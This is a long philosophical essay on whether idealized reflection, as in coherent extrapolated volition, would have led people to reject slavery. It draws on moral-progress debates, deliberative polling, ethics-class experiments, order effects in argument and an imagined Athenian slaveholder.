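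Moral disagreements may be less reassuring. Srinivasan doubts that she could persuade a sincere Catholic theologian by argument alone that homosexuality is permissible. Both may be intelligent and honest and know the same arguments, so she can only say that homosexuality is permissible, that she believes it is, and that she must therefore be the lucky one. Vavova rejects the same reasoning in the pet-therapy case. Srinivasan nevertheless thinks a person can know she is lucky in this way, and she thinks she knows it about her own feminist beliefs, though she admits this will not help anyone who has already lost confidence. She also suggests that the theologian might gain access to more evidence if something first enlivened his capacity for empathy.

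She sees a danger in "the tendency of precisely the wrong people to think themselves the lucky ones". Powerful groups have claimed this kind of luck to justify dominating others, and a planter could have thought himself lucky to be born into a civilisation that understood natural hierarchy. She finds the claim more plausible when Black women say their subjugation has taught them things about society that others miss. The former slaves Anderson discusses, who understood freedom better than many white abolitionists did, would be another example.

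People who now condemn slavery are lucky in the way that Darwin's successors are if the voter of 1750 would have come to agree with them after learning what they know and thinking it through. In that case he was in Paley's position, and the accidents that changed British opinion only spread a conclusion that he could have reached himself. If instead no fact or argument would have changed his mind, people who condemn slavery can still believe that he was wrong, but he could have said with equal sincerity that he was the lucky one.

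## Does it count in favour of a change that it can be justified in hindsight?

People who condemn slavery can explain how the voter of 1750 might have reasoned his way to their view, even if party politics and the loss of America did more to change British opinion. This is a rational reconstruction, an account of how good reasons could have led to a change, whatever actually caused it. Reichenbach used the term in the book where he separated discovery from justification. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later suggested, half joking, that historians of science should put the reconstruction in the main text and use footnotes to record where actual history differed from it.

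Someone reconstructing abolition as a rational change might argue that Europeans already accepted the golden rule, and that by the 1780s there was good evidence against their excuses for not applying it to slaves, so they should have given up slavery. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out most of what happened.

### Taylor's argument from transitions

The philosopher Charles Taylor gave such reconstructions a large role in moral argument. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) and several essays, he held that practical reasoning is comparative. One defends a view by showing that moving to it from an older view is a gain, rather than by proving it correct by standards that everyone accepts. The move is a gain if, for example, it clears up a contradiction or confusion, or takes account of something important that the older view ignored.

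In one of his examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes nobody can do both. When he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he realises he loves her. He can tell his new opinion is better without an independent test for love, because he reached it by clearing up a confusion and could return to the old one only by becoming confused again. So a change is a gain if the people who made it can explain what was wrong with the old view, and if nobody could explain the reverse change equally well as a correction.

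John Newton, the former slave-ship captain, is the closest parallel to Joe in the history of abolition, because he had held both views and could say what he had once failed to consider. But most of the change happened between generations, so few people could describe both views from experience.

The reverse step also happened in the American South. Many Southerners of Jefferson's generation called slavery an evil that they could not yet end. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good", and many Southern writers came to agree. They too said they were correcting an error, because the founders had been too fond of abstract ideas about equality. As later evidence, they cited the bloodshed of emancipation in Haiti, the fall in Jamaica's sugar output after its slaves were freed, and the way English mill owners treated workers they did not own.

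This story has the form Taylor requires, but it doesn't explain well why slaves kept running away. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, attributed the escapes to a mental illness he called drapetomania. Abolitionists could explain them without a special disease, since people run from whippings. They could also explain the shift in Southern opinion by the cotton boom, which had made slaves much more valuable.

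Taylor's argument therefore supports abolition where the dispute is about facts or consistency. It is much less useful against the clerk, who gave no weight to the suffering of Africans. His descendant can say that the clerk ignored something important, but the clerk would deny its importance. An ancient Greek could likewise say that modern people are wrong to ignore the gods.

### Values that meet a need

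Bernard Williams tried to vindicate truthfulness by describing the need it serves. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagined a small society whose members see different things and benefit from sharing what they know. They need informants who get things right and say what they believe. But a hunter who has found game has a reason to keep quiet about it, so the arrangement is unstable unless people value truthfulness for its own sake. Williams thought that someone who understood this could go on valuing truthfulness with more confidence. Matthieu Queloz, who developed the method in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), calls these accounts pragmatic genealogies. As Zhou explains, they trace ideas to basic human needs and concerns, whereas historical genealogies trace their actual causes.

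Nearly everyone needs honest informants, including liars, but slavery served the needs of some people at the expense of others. The belief that slaves were naturally inferior met a real need of the masters, who wanted to keep their slaves with a clear conscience. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, therefore objects to vindicating a value by its function. One has to approve of the function first, and believers in hierarchy would have been pleased to learn that their values kept them on top. Smyth also doubts that stories about imaginary societies can settle worries about real history, since nobody would defend the theory of relativity by pointing out that an invented people might have thought of it.

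His own genealogy relies on real events. It traces the change from what he calls natural order values, on which people at the bottom are inferior by nature, to emancipatory values, on which they should be liberated. He describes three conditions that made the change possible. People paid more attention to their inner lives, partly because of novels. They had more money, tools and knowledge, and railways and cities let them organise over long distances. Severe oppression then provoked them to demand protection. Whether such demands survived depended heavily on resources. The authorities killed about 100,000 of the 300,000 German peasants who revolted in 1524–25, whereas most of the rebels of 1848 suffered nothing worse than exile.

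Smyth wants to show that this was progress without assuming that emancipation is good. Someone who rejects modern theories of disease can still see that medicine has improved, because people live longer. Smyth argues that there is similar evidence against natural order values, which thrive where most people are poor, isolated and unable to express what they feel. No other kind of knowledge thrives only when people cannot use their ordinary abilities, so even a believer in hierarchy should find this suspicious.

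Zhou replies that part of this argument is a tautology, because Smyth counts knowledge among the resources that people lacked, and knowledge can't flourish where there is none. British history also poses a problem for Smyth. The slave trade was thriving when British readers were weeping over Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa*, and the merchants who ran it were rich, literate and well connected. Smyth could answer that the slaves were none of these things, and that slavery depended on keeping them that way. This is a good answer for slavery, but may not work for every bad idea that has spread through prosperous societies.

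### Arguments built backwards

All these accounts come from people who already knew which conclusion they wanted. Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* imagines a telephone to the ancient mathematician Archimedes that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. If a modern caller repeats his culture's view that women should vote, Archimedes hears ancient Greek culture's recommendation to install a virtuous tyrant. If the caller instead prepares careful philosophical arguments for equality before the law by looking for support for what his era already believes, Archimedes hears careful arguments for giving special privileges to wealthy male landowners.

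Yudkowsky argues that anyone looking for persuasive arguments against slavery has already turned against it, so that search cannot explain how the first opponents changed their minds. As he puts it, "If you know your desired destination, you are already there." In his thought experiment about calling Archimedes, the caller can send something useful only by using a method that could lead the caller away from his own culture's opinions. Archimedes would hear sincere doubts if the caller sincerely doubted how his own society settles questions, but would hear a clever defence of authority if the caller were only pretending.

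Thomas Clarkson comes close to passing this test, since he began his essay to win a prize, not to argue for abolition. Archimedes might hear Clarkson's method as advice to investigate a practice he had never questioned and act on what he found. That is good advice, but it would not direct him to slavery in particular. Clarkson had help finding that subject, because the man who set the essay question already opposed the slave trade, as did Benezet, whose book Clarkson used.

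One commenter complains that there is no unique way to match a modern line of thought with an ancient one. This makes it impossible to say exactly what Archimedes would hear, but an argument that people built by working backwards from a conclusion is still not evidence of how anyone could have found that conclusion.

Such an argument can be sound, whatever its origin. But the voter of 1750 would have to pick it out from all the others he could construct, without anyone telling him which conclusion it should reach. A justification found in hindsight can therefore support the new view while giving little reason to think reflection would have recovered it.

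### The symmetry test

One way to allow for hindsight is to have an equally able advocate present the losing view, or a change that people later regretted, as a discovery. The advocate has the same freedom to choose premises and examples. If the resulting account is just as convincing, the original reconstruction shows little except its author's skill. Calhoun's defence of slavery does worse on this test than the abolitionists' argument against it, mainly because of facts such as the escapes of enslaved people, but early twentieth-century eugenics is a harder case.

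Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people.

A eugenicist in 1927 could have told a story much like Taylor's. He could have said that earlier generations blamed poverty and "feeble-mindedness" on sin or bad luck because they knew nothing about genetics, and that people could see the mistake after scientists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1900. He could have added that the old morality neglected future generations, and attributed the resistance of his critics, many of them Catholic, to religious dogma. Smyth's conditions would not have ruled out his story, since eugenics won support in rich and literate countries,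 including Sweden.

Some of his story was wrong by the science of the time. Many eugenicists thought that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness, so that only people with two copies had the condition. Suppose that they were right, that people choose partners at random, and that the harmful version makes up a share *q* of all copies of the gene. The condition then affects a share *q*² of the population. If nobody who has it has children, the harmful version's share after *n* generations is *q*/(1 + *nq*). If the condition affects 1 person in 100, *q* starts at 0.1, and reducing the rate to 1 in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. The decline is slow because most of the harmful copies are in healthy carriers. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published this result in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*.

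A well-informed reflector would thus have expected little from sterilising the people affected. But some eugenicists concluded that they had to find the carriers as well. Better genetics could refute their forecasts without challenging their belief that the state may decide who is fit to be a parent. Revulsion at Nazi crimes probably did as much as genetics to discredit that belief, so here too one can ask whether reflection alone would have led people to reject it.

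In 1927, people could have justified eugenics in hindsight almost as well as they could justify abolition in 1850, so being able to justify a recent change is weak evidence for it. Abolition looks much better now because its defenders' factual claims have held up for nearly two centuries, while the eugenicists' claims have not.

### Huemer's argument from direction

An advocate can make a single change look like a discovery, but it would be harder to make many changes over several centuries go the same way. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that many changes have gone in a liberal direction and that moral realism explains why. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year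 in 1300 to about 3. Slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today.

Huemer thinks other explanations fail. Evolution is too slow to explain why racism declined among Americans in the 1960s. Saying that culture changed doesn't explain why it changed in this direction. Industry might have made slavery inefficient, but something else would have to explain the decline of torture, the spread of votes for women and the loss of enthusiasm for war. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these separate causes all favoured one coherent moral outlook. Huemer finds it simpler to suppose that liberalism is true and that people have gradually overcome the biases that kept them from seeing it. If he is right, the prospects for idealized reflection are good, because it would only speed up what people were already doing.

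Hopster (2019) replies in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that there is no great coincidence, because the changes were never independent. Campaigners for racial equality and for women's rights influenced each other. Countries copied, pressured and conquered one another, and many of them negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after the Second World War. Countries also became richer and more connected, which gave them similar problems to solve.

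Huemer asked how people could come to believe that there is no morally relevant difference between their own tribe and others, unless they intuited a moral truth. Hopster answers that people dislike being inconsistent. He admits that they can restore consistency by narrowing their concern as well as by widening it, so he relies on events such as the world wars to explain why they widened it. This counts against recovery, because reflectors in 1750 would want to be consistent but would not have lived through those events.

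In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) attributes the direction of moral change less to accident. Nomadic foragers join forces to stop any man from dominating the others, because hardly anyone likes being dominated. Farming later produced hierarchies with armies, which were much harder to resist, but majorities still demanded better treatment when they could. People also became more sensitive to suffering as their societies became safer and richer. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so this is a standard debunking argument.

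Cofnas uses the American Revolution as evidence. If the colonists had recognised a moral truth when they declared all men equal, they ought to have applied it to their slaves, but it is no surprise that they didn't if they only wanted better treatment for themselves. He also notes that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although Americans did not approve of murder before then. He concludes that convergence favours neither realism nor anti-realism, because both can predict it, and he doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

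### Replies on both sides

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's version of realism, on which moral facts are independent of what anyone wants. But some realists follow Hobbes in identifying moral truths with facts about enlightened self-interest. For them, Cofnas's history describes people discovering moral truth. The oppressed realise that they would be better off free, and they make oppressors who disagree worse off. This account is plausible for the slaves, but a planter who died rich in 1780 would not have learned that slavery was against his interests.

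Huemer rejected the idea that prosperity makes people liberal, partly because rich, secure aristocrats used to be among the worst oppressors. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* answers that wealth can affect whole societies without having the same effect on individuals within them. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number. The post also expresses doubt that moral opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago, which would mean they have changed without converging. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer thinks history does tend towards moral improvement, but he also denies that there is a convergence for realism to explain since, in his view, cultures have agreed on basic values all along.

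The dispute matters for recovery because the philosopher Michael Smith used past agreement to predict the results of ideal reasoning. He thought moral argument had settled many disagreements, so he expected fully rational and informed people to settle the rest. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that people may have come to agree for reasons unconnected with argument, so Smith needs separate evidence of how it happened. Zhou likewise recommends studying particular changes instead of grand narratives. The evidence on same-sex marriage suggests this is right, since support rose quickly while opinion on abortion, which Americans debated just as publicly, barely moved.

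### Why the past seems to lead to the present

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that past moral progress gives us only a weak reason to expect future convergence on the right values, because people absorb the values of their own time, and so history will seem to them to have moved towards the right view.

A toy example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose coin tosses determine a society's opinions on ten yes-or-no moral questions in 1750 and again in 2000. The society will probably have changed its mind on about five questions. By the standards of 2000, all of those changes are improvements. If all the later tosses had gone the other way, people would have been just as pleased with their history.

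Opinions chosen by coin toss would not normally fit together, and Huemer's case depends heavily on the coherence of liberal opinions. But people also look for principles that fit the opinions they already have, which is part of the method of reflective equilibrium, so they may have created some of this coherence after they formed the opinions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the known causes of progress may not last. Liberal values may have spread in one great wave that could easily have gone differently, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. They may suit industrial economies, and lose their advantage when human labour is no longer worth anything. Or countries may have adopted them to avoid war and make trade easier. Even a reliable cause might not be enough, because protests and strikes won many past improvements, and chickens cannot organise either. (They also compare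 moral reflection to a partly random walk, which would tend to take people further apart the longer it went on.)

They also suspect that people overlook moral losses. Total utilitarians, who want the sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible, might regret the decline in family size. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Many people who reject that view would still count factory farming as a loss. It did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals.

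Gwern Branwen's *The Narrowing Circle* argues against the idea that people steadily extend moral concern to more beings, and gives further examples of things that lost it. The ancient Greeks thought they owed a great deal to their gods. When a messenger reported that Pan had stopped him on the road and complained of neglect, his city made amends. Hardly anyone now feels an obligation to Pan. Snakes were once sacred in many places but are now treated as ordinary animals, and medieval courts sometimes tried rats and insects and acquitted them. Branwen also lists prisoners, fetuses and graves.

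That people no longer honour gods such as Pan is weak evidence against moral progress, because they stopped when they ceased to believe in them. Ideal reflectors with better information would presumably stop too. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps if he thinks he has no mice. By the same reasoning, some apparent moral gains are not real ones. The United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, but Branwen suspects this is only because no traitor could now put the country in serious danger.

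Prisoners, fetuses and farm animals are better evidence, because nobody doubts that they exist. Over recorded history, societies have variously treated abortion and infanticide as normal, required them for religious reasons, banned them and permitted them again. A liberal can defend legal abortion as a gain in women's freedom, but she has to argue about abortion itself, because the historical record shows no single direction. The voter of 1750 could not have relied on the direction of history either. The Atlantic slave trade had been growing for two centuries, so projecting that trend forward would have led him to predict more slavery.

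## What happens when real people are given more facts, time and argument?

Researchers cannot idealize anyone, but they have given people very small amounts of the facts, time and argument that idealization would add, and recorded their opinions before and after. Participants typically got a weekend of discussion, or a ten-page article and a 50-minute class, and they kept their ordinary biases. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people, by contrast, would know what the AI knows and think as fast as it does. If participants did not change their minds, we would learn little about ideal reflectors. But if the order or style of the arguments affected their conclusions, more arguments and more time would not obviously remove that influence.

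### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had good information and time to discuss it. The method resembles extrapolated volition but is more modest. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) counts 160 projects before its 2025 event in Pennsylvania.

In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared the 523 who finished with a control group of 844 who did not attend but answered the same questions at about the same times. The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, and questioned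 panels of rival experts. Experts with opposing views had checked the arguments. Participants never had to vote or reach agreement, and they gave their final answers in confidence, which reduced the pressure to conform.

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. After the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were closer together on 22 of them, while the control group had hardly changed. Here are four of the 26, with average support on a scale from 0 to 10:

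| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of public investment in clean energy | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

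Both parties became more welcoming to refugees and turned against the savings bonds, so they did not simply meet in the middle. On the Green New Deal they ended up slightly further apart, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the changes were very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal status fell from 79% to 40%.

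Every participant was a registered voter, so no undocumented immigrants took part. But many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. This fits the weaker version of Anderson's view, which allows other people to speak for an excluded group. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14.

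The weekend therefore combined facts, arguments and contact. When organisers of other deliberative polls tried to separate these, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, according to Fishkin and colleagues. This resembles the result of the canvassing experiments, in which arguments without an exchange of stories had no detectable effect. It also suggests that the "knew more" condition in Yudkowsky's formula may change people's views less than one would expect.

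### Did the changes last?

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that by July 2020, ten months after the event, participants had moved much of the way back to their original policy views. The remaining change was hard to distinguish from changes in the control group. Yet in October 2020 the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think deliberating made people more engaged in politics, which influenced how they voted. But it would be odd for a weekend to change people's votes after its effect on their policy views had largely gone. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may also have differed from the control group in ways the questionnaires missed.

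Some changes lasted better in a 2023 round on voting and elections, for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited nearly 600 people to meet online. The lab's *America in One Room* follow-up reports that support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50% to 65% and was still 58% three months later. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%. But the follow-up lists only policy changes that lasted, so it does not show how common lasting changes were. In the 2025 Pennsylvania round, support for helping Taiwan militarily against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69% among 175 participants. This is weaker evidence because the press release, Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, compares participants' answers only with their own earlier ones.

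Fishkin and colleagues do not see the fading as a problem, because they regard a deliberative poll as advice from people who have the arguments fresh in their minds. But the reason the changes faded matters for an extrapolation procedure. If participants forgot the arguments or went back to one-sided news, their answers at the end of the weekend are the better guide, because idealized versions of them would have neither problem. If the arguments instead looked weaker once participants were away from a friendly group, their answers ten months later were more considered. We cannot tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

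### A class on eating meat

Most questions in deliberative polls mix moral judgements with practical ones. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals in Dallas, for example, mentioned the national debt. The philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested moral argument more directly at the University of California, Riverside. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) describes how they disagreed beforehand about the likely result. Cokelet and Singer had taught the ethics of eating meat and expected students who studied it to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

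In one study of 1,143 students, about half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film. The rest studied charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

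The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude most snacks. Contrary to what Schwitzgebel had expected, the share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, while it stayed at 52% among the others. A second measure, using vouchers for a campus restaurant, showed no effect, but only a third of the students used their vouchers.

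All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and the film included upsetting footage, so something other than the argument may have changed students' behaviour. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up study of 730 students that used mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film to only half the classes. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference to opinions. Among the 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, possibly by more among those who saw the film. It did not fall in a comparison group.

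So an article and a discussion can change moral opinions without a shocking film. It is less clear how much of the change came from the reasoning. Students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, although all the students had read the same article. In one class a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Students whose assistants said they were vegetarian also agreed with the article more than those whose assistants said they ate meat.

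Argument may even have backfired in the 2020 experiment. The students who studied charity read an article in which Singer condemned spending on luxuries, and they were less inclined to avoid luxuries than students who read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, or seen more clearly how much they would have to give up.

The effect on behaviour may not last long either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

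### Professional philosophers

Even if one class can change behaviour, a series of studies by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found no sign that a career in ethics does. Ethicists were no better than other professors at giving to charity, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were also no less likely to steal library books or, in 1930s Germany, to join the Nazi party. Philosophers in general were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but said they ate it about as often.

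Recovering a moral change through reflection only requires people to reach the right judgement, so it is not a serious problem if philosophers say that eating meat is wrong but still eat it. Philosophers joining the Nazi party is more worrying. Some professors may have joined to protect their careers, but one would hope that years of thinking about ethics would at least have made philosophers more reluctant.

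Philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases are not especially stable either. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment in which philosophers and other people considered pairs of cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, and in the other the person can push a man in front of it. People were more likely to judge the two actions alike if they read about the pushing first. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other participants, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

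In a second experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers also gave different answers depending on whether the same outcome was described as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue were just as susceptible, and making people pause to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher might accept a principle because of the case she read first, then use that principle to correct her judgements about the others.

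### After hearing every argument

If a person's considered view is the one she would hold after hearing every argument, it can depend on the order in which she hears them. Suppose a woman starts out 50% confident that some practice is wrong, and each argument moves her 40% of the way towards certainty in its conclusion. If she hears the case against the practice first, her confidence rises to 70%, and the case in favour then lowers it to 42%. In the opposite order, her confidence falls to 30% and then rises to 58%, so she ends up thinking that the practice is probably wrong.

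A perfect Bayesian would reach the same conclusion whatever order the arguments came in, because multiplying odds by likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. An AI could remove the effect of order from the woman's reasoning only if it already knew how much weight each argument deserved, but the purpose of consulting her reactions was to learn those weights.

Presentation matters as well as order. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Some of this advantage may come from better arguments, but some may come from wording better suited to each listener. If a speaker can win most people over to either side of a question, their agreement is little evidence that the speaker's side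 is right. An AI that presented every argument accurately would still have to choose an order, a length and a tone, and those choices could steer people.

One precaution would be to repeat the extrapolation with the arguments in many orders and styles, and to act only on conclusions that recurred. If the answers varied, Yudkowsky would call the variation "spread" and want the AI to hold off. This would catch the problem in the example, but a stable conclusion can still be wrong.

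*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a small example of this. The researchers hoped to improve a language model's moral judgement by rewarding it for arguing well. They extracted 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model wrote eight answers at a time from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism, and compared them in pairs. The researchers then rewarded it for the answers it judged better argued. It judged arguments reasonably well. When it preferred the same argument whichever came first, human raters agreed with it about 79% of the time.

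Training made the model's verdicts firmer. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. After training, it also used words like "must" more often and "because" less often. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and was still about as likely to side with whichever person in a dispute was telling the story.

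De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, and finding the expected moral of a fable is a rough test of moral insight. People may also respond to practice in arguing differently from a language model. But the model became more consistent without becoming more accurate, which is a reason not to use stability as the main test of an extrapolation.

### Towards the truth?

The classroom experiments are good evidence that moral teaching can change moral opinions, but much weaker evidence that it moves people towards the truth, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check the answers against. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. Someone who distrusts those philosophers could regard the experiments as merely successful persuasion. It would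 help to know whether equally good teachers could move students as far towards a conclusion most philosophers reject.

Factual beliefs are easier to check. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, compared 962 Americans who discussed climate policy online in 2021 with a control group of 661. Participants who began with the most conservative views on climate policy became considerably more likely to accept factual statements about climate change. People whose beliefs changed more also tended to change their policy views more, though this doesn't prove that one change caused the other. These results offer some hope of correcting moral errors that rest on factual ones, but not errors like the clerk's.

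No participant in these experiments had to consider giving up a practice as central to the economy as slavery was in Jamaica. A student in Riverside who gave up hamburgers could buy a cheese quesadilla instead, and the voters in Dallas were rating policies they had no power to enact. Even with so little at stake, the students' opinions seem to have changed more than their purchases. A planter would have had far more to lose. Idealized reflection might make him more open to the argument, because he could consider it without first freeing anyone. But under CEV the AI would act on the result, so a planter who understood the procedure would still have a motive to resist the argument.

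## Would ideal reflectors from a slaveholding society reject slavery?

A Jamaican planter could read what abolitionists wrote, but a citizen of Athens in Aristotle's lifetime knew of no movement against slavery, though he might have met a few people who doubted that it was just. If idealized reflection would have led him to reject slavery, then reflection can lead people to moral views very different from those of the society they start in.

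A hypothetical Greek citizen of about 330 BC owns two slaves. One is a farmhand from Thrace, a non-Greek country to the north, whom he bought from a dealer. The other is a weaver from the Greek city of Thebes, which Alexander the Great destroyed in 335 BC, selling some 30,000 of its people into slavery. The citizen treats them no worse than his neighbours treat theirs, and has never asked whether he ought to own them. An AI has to work out what he would think under ideal conditions.

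### Two defences of slavery

Aristotle, who taught in Athens, defended slavery in the first book of his *Politics*. He held that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves about how to live. He thought such people are better off with a master, as animals are better off tame, and that many non-Greeks were natural slaves. He admitted that natural slaves often have the bodies of free men, so people cannot pick them out by sight.

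He also reported that some people disagreed, believing that only law made one man a slave and another free, and that slavery was unjust because it rested on force. He did not name them, but one may have been Alcidamas, a teacher of rhetoric. Alcidamas wrote a speech supporting the Messenians, Greeks whom Sparta had held in serfdom until Thebes freed them in about 370 BC. It contained the line "God has left all men free; nature has made no one a slave." The words survive because a later commentator copied them into notes on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Alcidamas may have been thinking only of the Messenians, and nothing suggests that he wanted Athenians to free their Thracian slaves, but the AI would not have to invent the idea that no one is a slave by nature.

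Greeks also commonly accepted that anything taken in war, including people, belonged to the victors. Aristotle had doubts about this rule because a war might be unjust and the noblest of men might be captured and sold. So the citizen has one defence for owning the Thracian, who is supposedly a natural slave, and another for owning the Theban, whose city lost a war.

### Correcting the citizen's beliefs

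Suppose the AI first gives him true beliefs. Athenians already had evidence against natural slavery, since a law of 375 BC made a slave in the market responsible for judging whether silver coins were genuine. A man who could not reason for himself could hardly have done that job. Once the citizen knew enough about Thracians, including how they ran their own affairs at home, he would have to stop believing that his farmhand needed a master.

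The citizen would also stop believing that every rich city needs slaves. Aristotle wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and the AI could tell the citizen about power looms. But the citizen does not own one, so he would still have to choose between keeping his enslaved weaver and giving up some comfort.

None of this affects his claim to own the weaver, because he never thought her inferior. Better information might tell him more about what she had lost, but Athenians already knew about such losses. In 415 BC, a few months after Athens had killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children, Euripides staged *The Trojan Women*. Athenians watched the widows of Troy wait to learn which Greek would own them, and continued to own slaves afterwards.

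Former slaves who owned slaves are an even harder case for the view that knowing what slavery is like is enough to make someone reject it. Pasion began as a slave in an Athenian bank and ended as its owner, a citizen and a slaveholder. According to Pliny the Elder, the Roman freedman Gaius Caecilius Isidorus left 4,116 slaves in his will in 8 BC. Both men knew slavery from experience, but they may have seen it as a prisoner can see prison, wanting to be released without thinking that prisons are wrong.

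Freedmen had not been typical slaves, however. Masters mostly freed people who worked in their homes and businesses, and presumably few came from the silver mines. A rich freedman also had as much to lose from abolition as anyone else. So these cases are good evidence that first-hand knowledge of slavery does not by itself make people reject it, but much weaker evidence about what people with that knowledge would think if they also overcame their self-interest.

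### Consistency, time and better character

The AI next looks for contradictions. Once Aristotle had the right facts, his own principles would condemn slavery:

1. Only a natural slave can rightly be a slave.
2. Nobody is a natural slave.
3. Therefore nobody can rightly be a slave.

Aristotle came close to stating the first premise himself when he criticised the law of war. An idealized Aristotle might therefore reject slavery fairly quickly. He would still think that if natural slaves existed, they would need masters, and he might apply this to people with severe mental disabilities.

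The citizen is harder to persuade because he never accepted the first premise. He thinks the winners of a war may own the losers. If he also feels, as Plato did, that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks, the AI can ask why Thracians deserve less. But he can remove the inconsistency by applying the law of war to everyone, including Greeks. If the AI asks how he would feel in the weaver's place, he can say he would be miserable but nobody would have wronged him. This answer is consistent, and the AI cannot use the golden rule to argue against it any further.

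With more time, he might ask which rules of war he would choose if he didn't know who would win. A captive loses far more than a captor gains, so prudence would favour a ban on enslaving captives. But he could regard the ban as a bargain between cities that might defeat each other, which would not protect Thracian villages that posed no threat to Athens. He would extend the ban to them only if he thought it sensible to ask what he would choose without knowing whether he was Greek.

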